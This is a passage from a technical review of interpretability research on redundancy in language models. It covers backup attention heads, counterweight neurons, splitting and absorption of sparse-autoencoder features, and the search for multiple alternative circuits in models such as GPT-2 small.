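Here q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, b is the activation of the backup, and n is the activation of a third component that does not affect the output. Both b and n are 1.

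When the primary set is present, the second term is zero whatever the value of b. Removing either b or n leaves the output unchanged, and the gradients with respect to both are zero. Since b and n also have the same activation, any score based only on activation, gradient and ablation effect must rank them equally. When the primary set is missing, the output equals b, so removing b reduces it from 1 to 0, while removing n still has no effect.

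The proof covers only scores that measure one component at a time. It doesn't rule out finding backups by comparing components in the intact model, for example by checking which heads tend to be active together.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. These interactions are the Harsanyi dividends described earlier, calculated for the change that removal causes. If the primary set contains B and D, then

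change in C's effect = I(B,C) + I(C,D) + I(B,C,D)

where I stands for the dividend of a group. In the dormant-backup column, removing B alone costs 2 points, removing C alone costs 0, and removing both costs 4, so I(B,C) is 2. C and D don't interact while B is present, so I(C,D) is 0. Removing all three costs 6 points, and subtracting the dividends of the smaller groups leaves 2 for I(B,C,D). The sum is 4, which matches the table.

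Measuring every dividend separately would take a number of runs that grows exponentially with the size of the primary set. CoAx obtains their sum directly, but the sum doesn't show which members of the primary set a candidate covers for, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel. The identity applies to the change in the logits themselves, whereas CoAx ranks candidates by the change in the *size* of the effect. If a candidate has no effect in the intact model, its score depends only on the interactions. Otherwise, the score also depends on whether the interactions push the output in the same direction as the candidate's original effect.

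### How well CoAx finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with the three name-movers as the primary set. The candidates were the other 141 heads, including the eight documented backups. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
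|---|---|
| effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| best gradient estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| effect of removing the head after the name-movers | 0.758 |
| growth in effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |
| growth in effect after removing the wrong three heads | about 0.40 |

To identify backup heads, it is better to rank heads by how much their effect grows when the name-movers are removed than by their effect after removal. Some heads have large effects whether or not the name-movers are present, and subtracting the original effect moves those heads down the ranking.

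The last row shows a test of whether other damage of the same size would also expose the backups. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in output. Removing these sets gave a ranking slightly worse than chance, with wide variation between sets. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name-movers in particular.

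The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but the top of the list was unreliable. Only four of the top eight heads were documented backups, as were about six of the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them worked at least as well, with an AUC of 0.984 and all eight backups in the top 20. But division becomes unstable for candidates with almost no effect in the intact model.

Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name-movers identified the backups with an AUC of 0.93, without any ablation. This ranking uses a relation between components, so it doesn't contradict the proof. It still requires knowing the primary set, though, and heads that are active together don't necessarily compensate for each other's removal.

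The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name-movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without removing anything. They selected heads that attend to the right name and copy it, but contribute little to the answer in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on the five heads on this list, three of which are documented backups.

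### Whether the backups carry the answer

Finding the right heads doesn't by itself show that the model relies on them. The most direct evidence comes from removing both groups together.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, whereas the effects of removing random sets of the same size are roughly additive. Either group can largely compensate for the loss of the other. But with all eleven removed, the average margin is still 1.27 and the model ranks the right name higher on 71 per cent of prompts, so by the usual threshold of zero, these heads don't form a breaking set for most prompts.

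Joint damage alone doesn't distinguish substitutes with constant outputs from backups whose outputs change. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name-movers and held the eight backups at the outputs they have in the intact model. This prevents a backup from responding but makes no difference to a substitute with a constant output. The margin fell by a further 0.57 points, so the response of these heads supports the answer. Holding CoAx's top eight heads fixed lowered the margin by 0.90 points, while holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

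Gong and colleagues also tested whether adding the recovered heads would make the published circuit behave more like the full model. They kept only the circuit's heads active by replacing the other heads' outputs with averages, then compared how much removing the name-movers lowered the margin in the circuit and in the full model. The difference between these two drops, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for the circuit without backups. Adding CoAx's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave about 0.50.

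However, the circuit with the eight documented backups had a gap of 0.30, and adding the heads with the largest effects after removal reduced the gap to 0.18. Those heads included only one documented backup, so a small gap doesn't show that a circuit contains the right heads. The researchers therefore also removed the name-movers together with either CoAx's top eight heads or the documented backups, and compared the results. The margins differed by 0.99 points on average, not much less than the 1.24 points for random heads.

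The evidence from other circuits and models is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of attention head in GPT-2 small, CoAx's ranking agreed with the repair measured by holding heads fixed in 11 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight larger models, the researchers removed the heads that continue a repeated sequence, along with ten more that CoAx had selected. This always did more damage than removing ten random heads in place of CoAx's ten. But choosing the extra heads with the best gradient ranking from the intact model did slightly more damage, averaging 6.9 times the random level across model families, compared with 6.7 times for CoAx.

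### Choosing the primary set

CoAx doesn't find the primary set, so the analyst has to supply it. For GPT-2 small this was easy, because other researchers had already mapped the circuit.

CoAx can find backups even when only some of the name-movers are removed. Its AUC was 0.94 with one of the three removed and 0.97 with two. Removing unrelated heads lowers the score more than leaving some name-movers in place. Removing one unrelated head along with all three name-movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and removing four lowered it to 0.74. An analyst who is unsure whether a component belongs in the set to remove may therefore do better to leave it out.

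Mueller pointed out that when components are exact substitutes, there may be no obvious place to start, because none looks primary. An analyst could start from a weaker clue, such as similar activations among features, and then test those features by removing them all at once.

The search can continue after the first ranking, because removing a newly found backup along with the primary set may expose another backup. Each further round needs only one new baseline and one new run per remaining candidate, since the researcher can reuse the measurements from the intact model.

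### Counterweights and the size of an ablation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain self-repair differently in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that many apparent backups already respond to the main signal in the intact model, often by opposing it. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, so part of the answer survives without any component switching on. This extends Rushing and Nanda's finding about neurons that work against a head.

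Ahmad and colleagues had four instruction-tuned models judge whether factual statements were true or false. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and had seven to nine billion parameters each. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The margin was the average score of the words for the correct verdict minus the average score of the words for the wrong one.

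In each model, they found one or two neurons, the core, that carry much of the verdict. They then varied the strength of the core's signal instead of simply deleting it. For each pair of statements, let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement being tested and m the midpoint between its activations on the two statements. Setting the neuron to a value v gives it a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

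A dose of 1 leaves the model intact. A dose of 0 sets the neuron to the midpoint, where it pushes the model towards neither verdict. A dose of −1 gives the neuron its value from the partner statement, which inverts its signal.

Ordinary ablation can mislead because setting a neuron to zero doesn't always remove its signal. Suppose, as an invented example, that the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model towards "false" twice as hard as a normal inversion. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of 2, which doubles the signal for the correct answer. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements usually gives a dose closer to 0, but the dose can still be extreme when the two activations are close together.

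### A linear law for the response

Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how other directions in the network respond to the dose. Their candidates were neurons, single outputs of attention heads and directions obtained by decomposing the model's weights. They chose directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake" at the output.

To measure a direction's contribution, they gave it the value it takes on the partner statement and recorded how much the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. They repeated this at each dose, setting the core to the mirror-image dose on the partner statement. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

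E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and it can differ between true and false statements. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. If γ is negative, the direction helps more as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the direction passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay.

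One counterweight in Gemma is a neuron that promotes the word "wrong". Its contributions on true and false statements sum to −2.1 in the intact model and 1.1 when the core is inverted. Linear interpolation gives about −0.5 at a dose of 0, where the core's signal is absent. The neuron therefore opposes the correct verdict less without the signal, but supports it only when the core pushes towards the wrong one.

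Of the 81 directions the core can influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line to measurements at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 per cent of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model.

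The size of the slope can also be partly predicted from the weights, without running the model. The more closely the core's output direction matches the direction a component reads, the steeper that component's slope tends to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation, though the match doesn't predict whether a direction will be a counterweight or a relay.

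Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below the 30 per cent that Rushing and Nanda estimated for attention heads. The interventions differ, because removing a head often shrinks the activation vector and inverting a neuron may not. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads kept 81 per cent of their growth under CoAx when normalisation was held fixed, so normalisation doesn't explain most of their response either.

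Ahmad and colleagues also applied their test to the name-moving circuit in GPT-2 small. Their intervention could reach ten heads. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes.

The law has only limited support outside these cases because the main experiments used one task and read the answer at one position, and the researchers chose directions with a recognisable link to truth or falsity. The ratio of counterweights to relays may differ for other components. The responses follow the line only for doses between −1 and 1, and level off beyond that. Tests at intermediate doses show that the response is smooth, but other smooth curves might fit as well. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of statements, so they could form a line even if the response switched on abruptly at a different dose for each statement.

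### A large share of the effect without indispensability

The same experiments show that a component can account for most of an effect without being indispensable. Inverting the core removed 52.7 per cent of the verdict effect (the margin on true statements plus the margin on false ones) in Llama, 53.9 per cent in Gemma, 54.9 per cent in Qwen and 56.6 per cent in Mistral. No other direction the researchers tested had comparable control over the verdict.

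Yet 43 to 47 per cent of the effect remained, and on average all four models still gave the correct verdict on both kinds of statement. Inversion is a harsher test than removing the signal, because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The average verdict changed only at some dose between −1 and −3, outside the range in which the linear law holds.

The core is therefore not indispensable under this intervention if the threshold is zero on the average margin, but it would be if the threshold were half the original effect. We can't tell which description applies from a report that one neuron accounts for 53 per cent of a behaviour.

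### Telling a backup from a counterweight

A backup and a counterweight can respond to an ablation in the same way, but removing them has different results. The first two columns of the next table use invented numbers. The primary component adds 4 points in the intact model. The counterweight subtracts 2 points only while the primary is present, and the backup adds 2 points only when the primary is missing. The last column gives the average margins that Gong and colleagues measured, with the three name-movers as the primary and the eight documented backups as the other component.

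| What the researcher removes | Margin with a counterweight | Margin with a dormant backup | Margin in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 5 | 5 | 2.57 |
| the primary | 3 | 3 | 2.29 |
| the other component | 7 | 5 | 2.27 |
| both | 3 | 1 | 1.27 |

Removing only the primary gives the same result in both invented cases, one where the other component is a counterweight and one where it is a dormant backup. Removing only the other component raises the margin if it is a counterweight and leaves it unchanged if it is a backup. After the primary has been removed, removing the other component as well lowers the margin by 2 points if it is a backup but does not lower it if it is a counterweight.

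As a group, the eight heads in GPT-2 small behave like backups. Removing them lowers the margin by 0.30 points in the intact model and by 1.02 points after the name-movers have been removed. They already help a little when the name-movers are present. Their direct contribution to the margin is 0.57 points in the intact model and rises to 1.68 when the name-movers are missing.

This doesn't contradict the finding that all seven heads following the linear law have negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight only by its slope, which measures how its contribution changes. Whether it opposes the answer depends on the sign of the contribution, so the label also covers a head that supports the answer in the intact model and supports it more when the signal weakens.

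Reducing the signal gradually tests whether a backup switches on at some threshold or responds in proportion to the loss. Gong and colleagues scaled the name-movers' outputs down in steps of a quarter and measured the average drop from removing a backup head at each step. The drop grew almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 points. In this respect the backups behave as Ahmad and colleagues predict, with no sign of a threshold. But a linear response can't show that a component is an opponent rather than a backup. In the small network that Gong and colleagues use for their proof, the drop from removing the backup is 1 − q, so it too would grow linearly if q fell gradually from 1 to 0.

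CoAx tends to exclude pure counterweights because it ranks components by how much the size of their effect grows. The invented counterweight has an effect of −2 points in the intact model and none when the primary is missing, so its CoAx score would be negative. Ranking components by the change in their signed contribution doesn't separate counterweights from backups, because a rise from −2 to 0 counts the same as a rise from 0 to 2. When Gong and colleagues tried such a ranking, its top eight repeatedly included a head known for lowering the score of the right name.

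Both kinds of compensation may occur in GPT-2 small. When the name-movers are removed, the documented backups add 1.11 more points to the margin than they do in the intact model. The combined direct contribution of the other 133 heads rises by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. Their total was negative in the intact model, so some of them must have been opposing the answer. The totals don't show how much of the rise comes from weaker opposition and how much from undocumented backups.

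A backup can help preserve the answer when the primary is missing, so it may be a redundant member of the mechanism and belong in a preserving set. A pure counterweight doesn't belong in one, because it only lowers the margin. Stopping the behaviour may require removing the backups along with the primary, but removing a counterweight while any of the signal remains would strengthen the answer.

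## Checking whether the redundancy comes from the feature dictionary

The backups in GPT-2 small are attention heads, which are part of the model itself. SAE features depend on both the model and the SAE, so retraining the SAE can produce different features for the same model. When several SAE features seem able to replace one another, the model may have several ways of producing the behaviour, or it may have only one, which the SAE has divided among several features.

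### One direction, several verdicts

Suppose an activation contains a single direction with strength 6, and the behaviour occurs if that strength is above 3. An SAE could represent the direction with one feature or with several that point the same way. The table uses invented numbers, and the model is the same in every row.

| How the SAE divides the strength | Smallest removal that ends the behaviour | Verdict |
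|---|---|---|
| 6 | the only feature | indispensable |
| 3 + 3 | either feature | both indispensable |
| 2 + 2 + 2 | any two features | all three redundant |
| 4 + 1 + 1 | the feature of 4 | one indispensable, two irrelevant |
| ten features of 0.6 | any five features | all ten redundant |

When a dictionary splits the direction into three features of strength 2, removing one leaves a strength of 4 and the behaviour continues, but removing any two leaves 2 and ends it. Each pair is a minimal preserving set, and no feature belongs to all three pairs, so none is indispensable. If the researcher merges the three, the merged feature is indispensable, because removing it leaves nothing. Splitting the same direction into ten features of strength 0.6 gives 252 minimal breaking sets.

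Testing every subset wouldn't reveal the problem, because the measurements are correct. Removing one of three equal pieces is the same as reducing the direction to two-thirds of its strength. The experiment shows only that the behaviour doesn't need the direction's full strength, which we earlier called surplus.

Like other cases of surplus, splitting one direction across several features produces no interactions if the margin responds in proportion to the direction's strength. The split can look like substitution only if the margin levels off as the direction gets stronger. Features of one SAE at the same layer and token also can't act as dormant backups for one another, because the usual method of removing a feature leaves the others at their original strengths.

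### Splitting, absorption and sharding

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. In one SAE, they found two features for the letter L, one active on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L".

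This is splitting, in which several narrower features represent a concept that one feature could represent. If a researcher tests the L task on a mixture of lower-case and capitalised words, removing either feature would affect only some of the words. Each might therefore look dispensable, whereas a single L feature in a smaller dictionary would look indispensable. Chanin and colleagues don't consider such splits a problem in themselves, since both features are easy to recognise and the distinction can be useful.

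Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE had a feature that was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. That component was about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of letter information. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's answer. Removing only the part of it without the letter component had no significant effect.

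Removing the general S feature while the model reads "short" has no effect, which makes it look as if the model doesn't need the letter information or has a backup for it. Meanwhile, the "short" feature looks indispensable to spelling because of a component that isn't described by its label.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial activations made from four directions at right angles to one another. When the directions occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. When one direction (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's feature was inactive whenever the child was present, and the child's feature pointed along the sum of the two directions.

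This happens because the penalty that makes SAEs sparse is lower when one feature represents both parent and child. If the parent and child directions are perpendicular and each has length 1, representing them separately takes two features with a total strength of 2. A single feature along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2 (about 1.41).

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a third pattern, feature sharding. An SAE's encoder computes how active each feature is, and a feature's decoder direction is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Shards have nearly the same decoder direction, but the encoder makes them active in different contexts. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical example of a colour direction spread over several features, each of which also requires some unrelated context, such as gendered language.

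Zhang and Wang's real example comes from Pythia-160M, where one feature is active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but both were active on only seven. Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the activation on 18 prompts where neither feature was active, such as "The organization has one clear". The two directions raised the score of "aim" by 0.56 and 0.61 points on average, and their average effect was 0.47 points larger than that of two control directions. The test is narrow because they chose "aim" after exploratory runs and measured no other word.

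Shards can wrongly look redundant, as the three features in section 2 do. Suppose a direction is necessary on every prompt, but each of three shards supplies it on a different third of them. Removing one shard leaves the behaviour on 67 per cent of prompts, and removing two leaves it on 33 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, all three look redundant. But on any single prompt, one shard is indispensable and the other two do nothing.

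### Comparing decoder directions

A researcher can look for divided features in four steps.

1. Compare the decoder directions of the features in the group.
2. Find the tokens on which each feature is active.
3. Merge the features that appear to share a direction, and repeat the removal test.
4. Repeat the procedure with a dictionary of another size or from another training run.

The comparison in step 1 needs only the SAE's weights. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

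cos(i, j) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (|dᵢ| |dⱼ|)

which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. Zhang and Wang call a pair redundant if its similarity is at least 0.7. That is a fairly loose standard, because the two directions can still be 46 degrees apart.

They evaluated more than 600 SAEs of seven designs, mostly for models with 70 million to 2.7 billion parameters. For each feature, they measured dominance, its average share of the total activation of all features. In standard SAEs, 26.1 per cent of the ten most dominant features had a redundant partner within the most dominant quarter of the dictionary. Across the seven designs, this share ranged from 20.8 to 40.3 per cent. Counting partners anywhere in the dictionary raised the standard SAEs' figure to 93.3 per cent.

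Such pairs are much rarer further down the ranking. Even within the most dominant quarter, only 0.2 to 3.8 per cent of all features had a redundant partner, depending on the design. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* chooses candidates by how active they are, so it tends to draw them from the part of the dictionary where near-duplicates are most common.

The figure of 26.1 per cent is for a threshold of 0.7. A stricter threshold can only lower it, because every pair that passes at 0.8 also passes at 0.7. Zhang and Wang varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 in a separate test of whether redundant pairs are concentrated among dominant features. The most dominant quarter of features had the most redundant pairs in 72 to 83 per cent of SAEs, depending on the threshold. That count excluded pairs with inactive features only from the least dominant quarter, which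 favours their claim. Without this exclusion, the range was 45 to 67 per cent. When they excluded inactive features from all four quarters and used a threshold of 0.7, features in the most dominant quarter typically had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Similar directions are only a moderate guide to similar meanings. Zhang and Wang had a language model write a description of each feature, and compared the similarity of descriptions with the similarity of directions for 95,206 pairs of features. The rank correlation was 0.42.

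The comparison can also miss absorption. In the artificial example, the child's feature barely passes, with a similarity of 0.71 to the parent's. The "short" feature would not pass, since it had a similarity of only 0.12 to the letter direction that Chanin and colleagues found with a linear probe.

Comparing feature directions also misses features that point in different directions but have the same effect on later components. Suppose two features have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their similarity is −0.28, so they look unrelated. But if the next component reads only the first coordinate, both features give it the same signal, and either may be able to replace the other. To find such pairs, a researcher has to compare the features' effects on later activations or on the output.

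### Looking at which features are active together

In a 2024 summer research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for SAE features in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B that are often active on the same token. They scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They then removed the links between the least similar pairs until no connected group had more than 200 features.

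Most features ended up on their own, but a small fraction formed clusters. The comparison covered SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 features, all for the same layer of GPT-2 small. In the larger dictionaries, features were active together less often and the clusters were smaller. The model was the same throughout, so cluster size depends partly on the dictionary.

Zhang and Wang combined this kind of measurement with the comparison of directions. They matched feature pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7 to pairs from the same SAE that had a similarity below 0.3 and whose features were active about equally often.

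| Tokens on which the two features are active | Similar directions | Dissimilar directions |
|---|---|---|
| nearly the same | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| one feature's tokens mostly included in the other's | 16.1% | 1.2% |
| almost entirely different | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| partly overlapping | 34.9% | 16.7% |

Pairs in the top row could be pieces of one direction, like the three features of 2. Zhang and Wang argue that training should merge features with matching encoders, because merging them lowers the penalty. This is true if the penalty counts active features, but a standard SAE's penalty depends on their total strength, so three features with strength 2 along the same direction incur the same penalty as one with strength 6.

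Pairs with similar directions and different tokens could be shards. Different tokens alone are not evidence of sharding, since most pairs with dissimilar directions also have different tokens. Zhang and Wang therefore asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the contexts in which such pairs were active. It classified 15.8 per cent of the pairs as two variants of a common type in both passes, and it lacked the evidence to judge 51.4 per cent. One confirmed pair, with a similarity of 0.76 and no tokens in common, had one feature for "they" and another for "he" and "she". Their contexts are closely related, so the pair may reflect a distinction that the model under study uses.

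Features can also be active together because they represent different parts of a meaning. Clarke and colleagues found one feature in Gemma-2-2B for "some of" and another for "all of". Both were active on "most of", and their relative strengths separated "many of" from "almost all of". Merging them as duplicates would erase that distinction. In GPT-2 small, one feature looked like a second "Tuesday" feature until the researchers examined it alongside the features for individual days and found that it marked any weekday without a space before it.

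Looking only for features that are active together can also miss related ones. Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe to find a direction for number words from "one" to "ten" in Gemma-2-2B. The feature for "one" matched this direction more closely than the features in the number-word cluster did, but it was rarely active alongside other number features, so the cluster didn't include it. Clarke and colleagues suggest absorption may be the cause.

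### Merging features and testing again

To merge features that are active together, a researcher adds up their contributions and keeps or removes the sum as a unit. For shards, the merged feature is whichever shard is active, and the test needs prompts from all the shards' contexts.

The result needs careful interpretation, because merging *any* complete group of substitutes produces an indispensable feature. Merging B, C and D in the five-feature example would produce one, but it wouldn't make them one thing in the model.

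A better test uses the direction of only one member. Call this direction u, with a length of 1, and subtract from the group's contribution the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − Σ zᵢ(dᵢ · u)u

where the sum runs over the features in the group. If the features are pieces of one direction, this removes all of them and the behaviour ends. If B, C and D are at right angles and u is B's direction, it removes only B, and the behaviour survives.

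This version also works for absorption, where removing whole features would take away too much. With u as the letter direction, it would remove the letter information from the "short" feature and keep the rest of the word's meaning. Chanin and colleagues ran the reverse test, removing everything except the letter component, and found no significant effect.

Adding features to a group one by one can also put dissimilar features together. Two features that each have a similarity of 0.7 to a third can be at right angles to each other, so every member needs to be compared with every other. The group can also miss part of the direction, which may remain in a less similar feature or in the reconstruction error and sustain the behaviour. Setting the entire activation's component along u to its average value covers those parts too.

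None of these tests shows how many components produce the direction. In GPT-2 small, removing the direction that raises the score of "Mary" near the output would cancel the direct contributions of the name-mover heads and their backups together. The direction could therefore be indispensable even though these heads can replace one another. Merging SAE features can't show whether the heads are redundant, because that depends on the model and not on the feature dictionary.

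### Repeating the test with another dictionary

If changing only the SAE changes whether a feature is judged redundant or indispensable, that judgement doesn't depend on the model alone. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Beyond Redundancy*, using SAEs for GPT-2 that consist of many small expert networks. In an existing design that uses one expert at a time, different experts often learned the same features. Their own design uses several at once and amplifies the differences between features, and they report 99 per cent less redundancy. Both designs were applied to the same model, so nearly all the duplication they measured came from the dictionary.

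Individual features are hard to compare across dictionaries. Zhang and Wang cite a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only 30 per cent of their features. It is therefore better to compare directions and how much of each the behaviour needs. In the table at the start of this section, the verdict differs between rows, but the behaviour always stops when the strength falls to 3.

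No dictionary size is neutral, because a small dictionary may merge things that the model represents separately, and a large one may split a single thing into several features. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only when the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest.

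Agreement between dictionaries can also mislead, because the same training penalty affects all of them. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, across three model families, so a general feature could look dispensable on the same words in several dictionaries. A direction from a linear probe avoids that bias, but researchers still need to test the effect of removing it, because Guo and colleagues found that probes often fail to predict the effects of interventions.

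## Searching the whole model for alternative sets

A feature that is indispensable within a small pool may be replaceable in a larger one. In the five-feature example, B is replaceable when the pool includes C or D. To rule out substitutes altogether, researchers would have to test every combination of components in the model, which is possible only in very small networks. In larger networks, they learn a family of circuits, repeat a search with a penalty for overlap, or delete the first circuit and search again.

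### Enumerating the circuits of a toy network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested every possible circuit in networks small enough to allow it. One network computed exclusive-or and had two hidden layers of three neurons each. In that network, 85 circuits gave the correct output on all the validation data when run without the other neurons and connections. This count overstates the number of real alternatives, because some of the 85 contain smaller working circuits.

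They also looked for ways to describe each circuit as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR. They counted a description as valid if every neuron's activations separated cleanly into the 0s and 1s of its gate. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 valid descriptions each, so knowing exactly which connections are enough for a behaviour doesn't show how they produce it.

The number of circuit descriptions grew quickly with network size. The median was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and about 910,000 with five, even though the researchers left out the densest circuits. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the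 problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

### Learning a family of minimal circuits

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to propose promising sets instead of testing every possible set. The program learns from tests of whether each proposed set preserves the behaviour. The "minimal witnesses" in the title are minimal preserving sets.

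Tsui and colleagues credit each set the program proposes by comparing it with the others in its batch. Under monotonicity, every larger set that contains an accepted set would also pass, so the accepted set "covers" those larger sets. A proposal's credit is the coverage that the batch would lose without it. Rewarding the program for every accepted set doesn't work, because it can always propose a very large one. Adding a reward for small size makes it propose the smallest set over and over.

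Suppose a batch for the five-feature example contains {A,B}, {A,C} and {A,B,E}.

| Proposal | Subsets it covers | Subsets that only it covers |
|---|---|---|
| {A,B} | 8 | 2 |
| {A,C} | 8 | 4 |
| {A,B,E} | 4 | 0 |

{A,B,E} earns nothing, because {A,B} already covers everything it covers. The batch covers 12 of the 14 preserving sets and misses {A,D} and {A,D,E}, so proposing {A,D} next would earn credit. (The published method gives larger subsets more weight instead of counting them all equally.)

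Tsui and colleagues tested the method on logic formulas with 14 variables and 16 to 19 known minimal sets each. It found 67 per cent of the sets, compared with 24 per cent for the best alternative methods. Because it missed about a third of them, a member shared by all the sets it finds may be absent from one it misses.

They then searched the 476 attention heads and MLP blocks of Qwen3-1.7B for circuits that answer multiple-choice questions. To test a set of components, they replaced the activations of all the others with those from another prompt in the same task. The set passed if the KL divergence from the model's original predictions was less than 20 per cent of the divergence when every component was replaced. For three subjects, they found 14, 10 and 8 circuits, with median sizes of 55, 67 and 49 components. Of the 189, 230 and 136 components that appeared in at least one circuit for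 the subject, only 7, 15 and 10 appeared in all of them.

These shared components may be indispensable, and removing each one from the intact model would test this. The researchers checked only that the circuits are locally minimal. The search would also miss components that supply the same signal on every prompt of the task, as Yavuz's 12 neurons did for capital cities.

### Penalising overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) reject the common assumption that each task has a unique or nearly unique circuit. They searched the roughly 32,500 connections between components in GPT-2 small for circuits that can perform a task with every other connection set to zero. They call such circuits sheaves.

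Their search gives each connection e an adjustable score lₑ, which it converts into a probability σ(lₑ) of keeping the connection. It then adjusts the scores to minimise

fidelity + λₛ × sparsity + λ꜀ × completeness + λₒ × overlap

where the λs are fixed weights. The first term penalises wrong answers from the circuit, and the second penalises keeping many connections. The third favours circuits whose removal stops the rest of the model from doing the task. The fourth, which is new, adds up the keep-probabilities of connections that earlier circuits used and divides by the total number of connections. A new circuit can still reuse a connection if doing so improves the other terms enough.

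The tasks included several kinds of grammatical agreement, choosing the right name after "John gave a drink to", and completing parameter names in Python function documentation. Overlap is again the number of members the two circuits share, divided by the number that are in at least one of them.

| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap in connections, with penalty | Overlap in connections, without penalty | Overlap in components, with penalty |
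|---|---|---|---|---|
| choosing a name | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 64.2% |
| "himself" or "herself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 62.1% |
| "these eyes", not "these eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 55.3% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 93.0% |

The two circuits for choosing a name had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. For the Python task, the circuits overlap by 11 per cent, whereas random circuits of typical size would overlap by less than 2 per cent. The circuits use many of the same components (last column), so they differ mainly in how information travels between those components.

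How much the circuits vary also depends on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues repeated the name task with another search method, Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6 per cent when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. A third method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time. It returned different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it visited the heads of a layer, but all of these circuits shared 174 connections, about half of the average circuit's 353.

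### The connections that every circuit shares

Chen and colleagues ran the search with the overlap penalty 20 times for each task. Together, the 20 circuits for choosing a name used 7,382 different connections, but only 11 of these (0.15 per cent) appeared in every circuit. They found the same pattern in Pythia-160M, although its circuits chose the right name only 80 per cent of the time on average. They take such figures as evidence against a common core.

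However, this percentage can only fall or stay the same as researchers add more circuits, because the shared set never grows and the combined set never shrinks. Even four circuits of this size, chosen at random, would usually have no connection in common. The 11 connections alone are also enough to produce the right name more than 90 per cent of the time, so they look much more like a core than the percentage suggests.

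An exhaustive search of these 11 connections found that three alone reach 86.7 per cent. They form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output. Chen and colleagues removed these three connections from the otherwise intact model.

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| any two | 31.3 to 31.6% |
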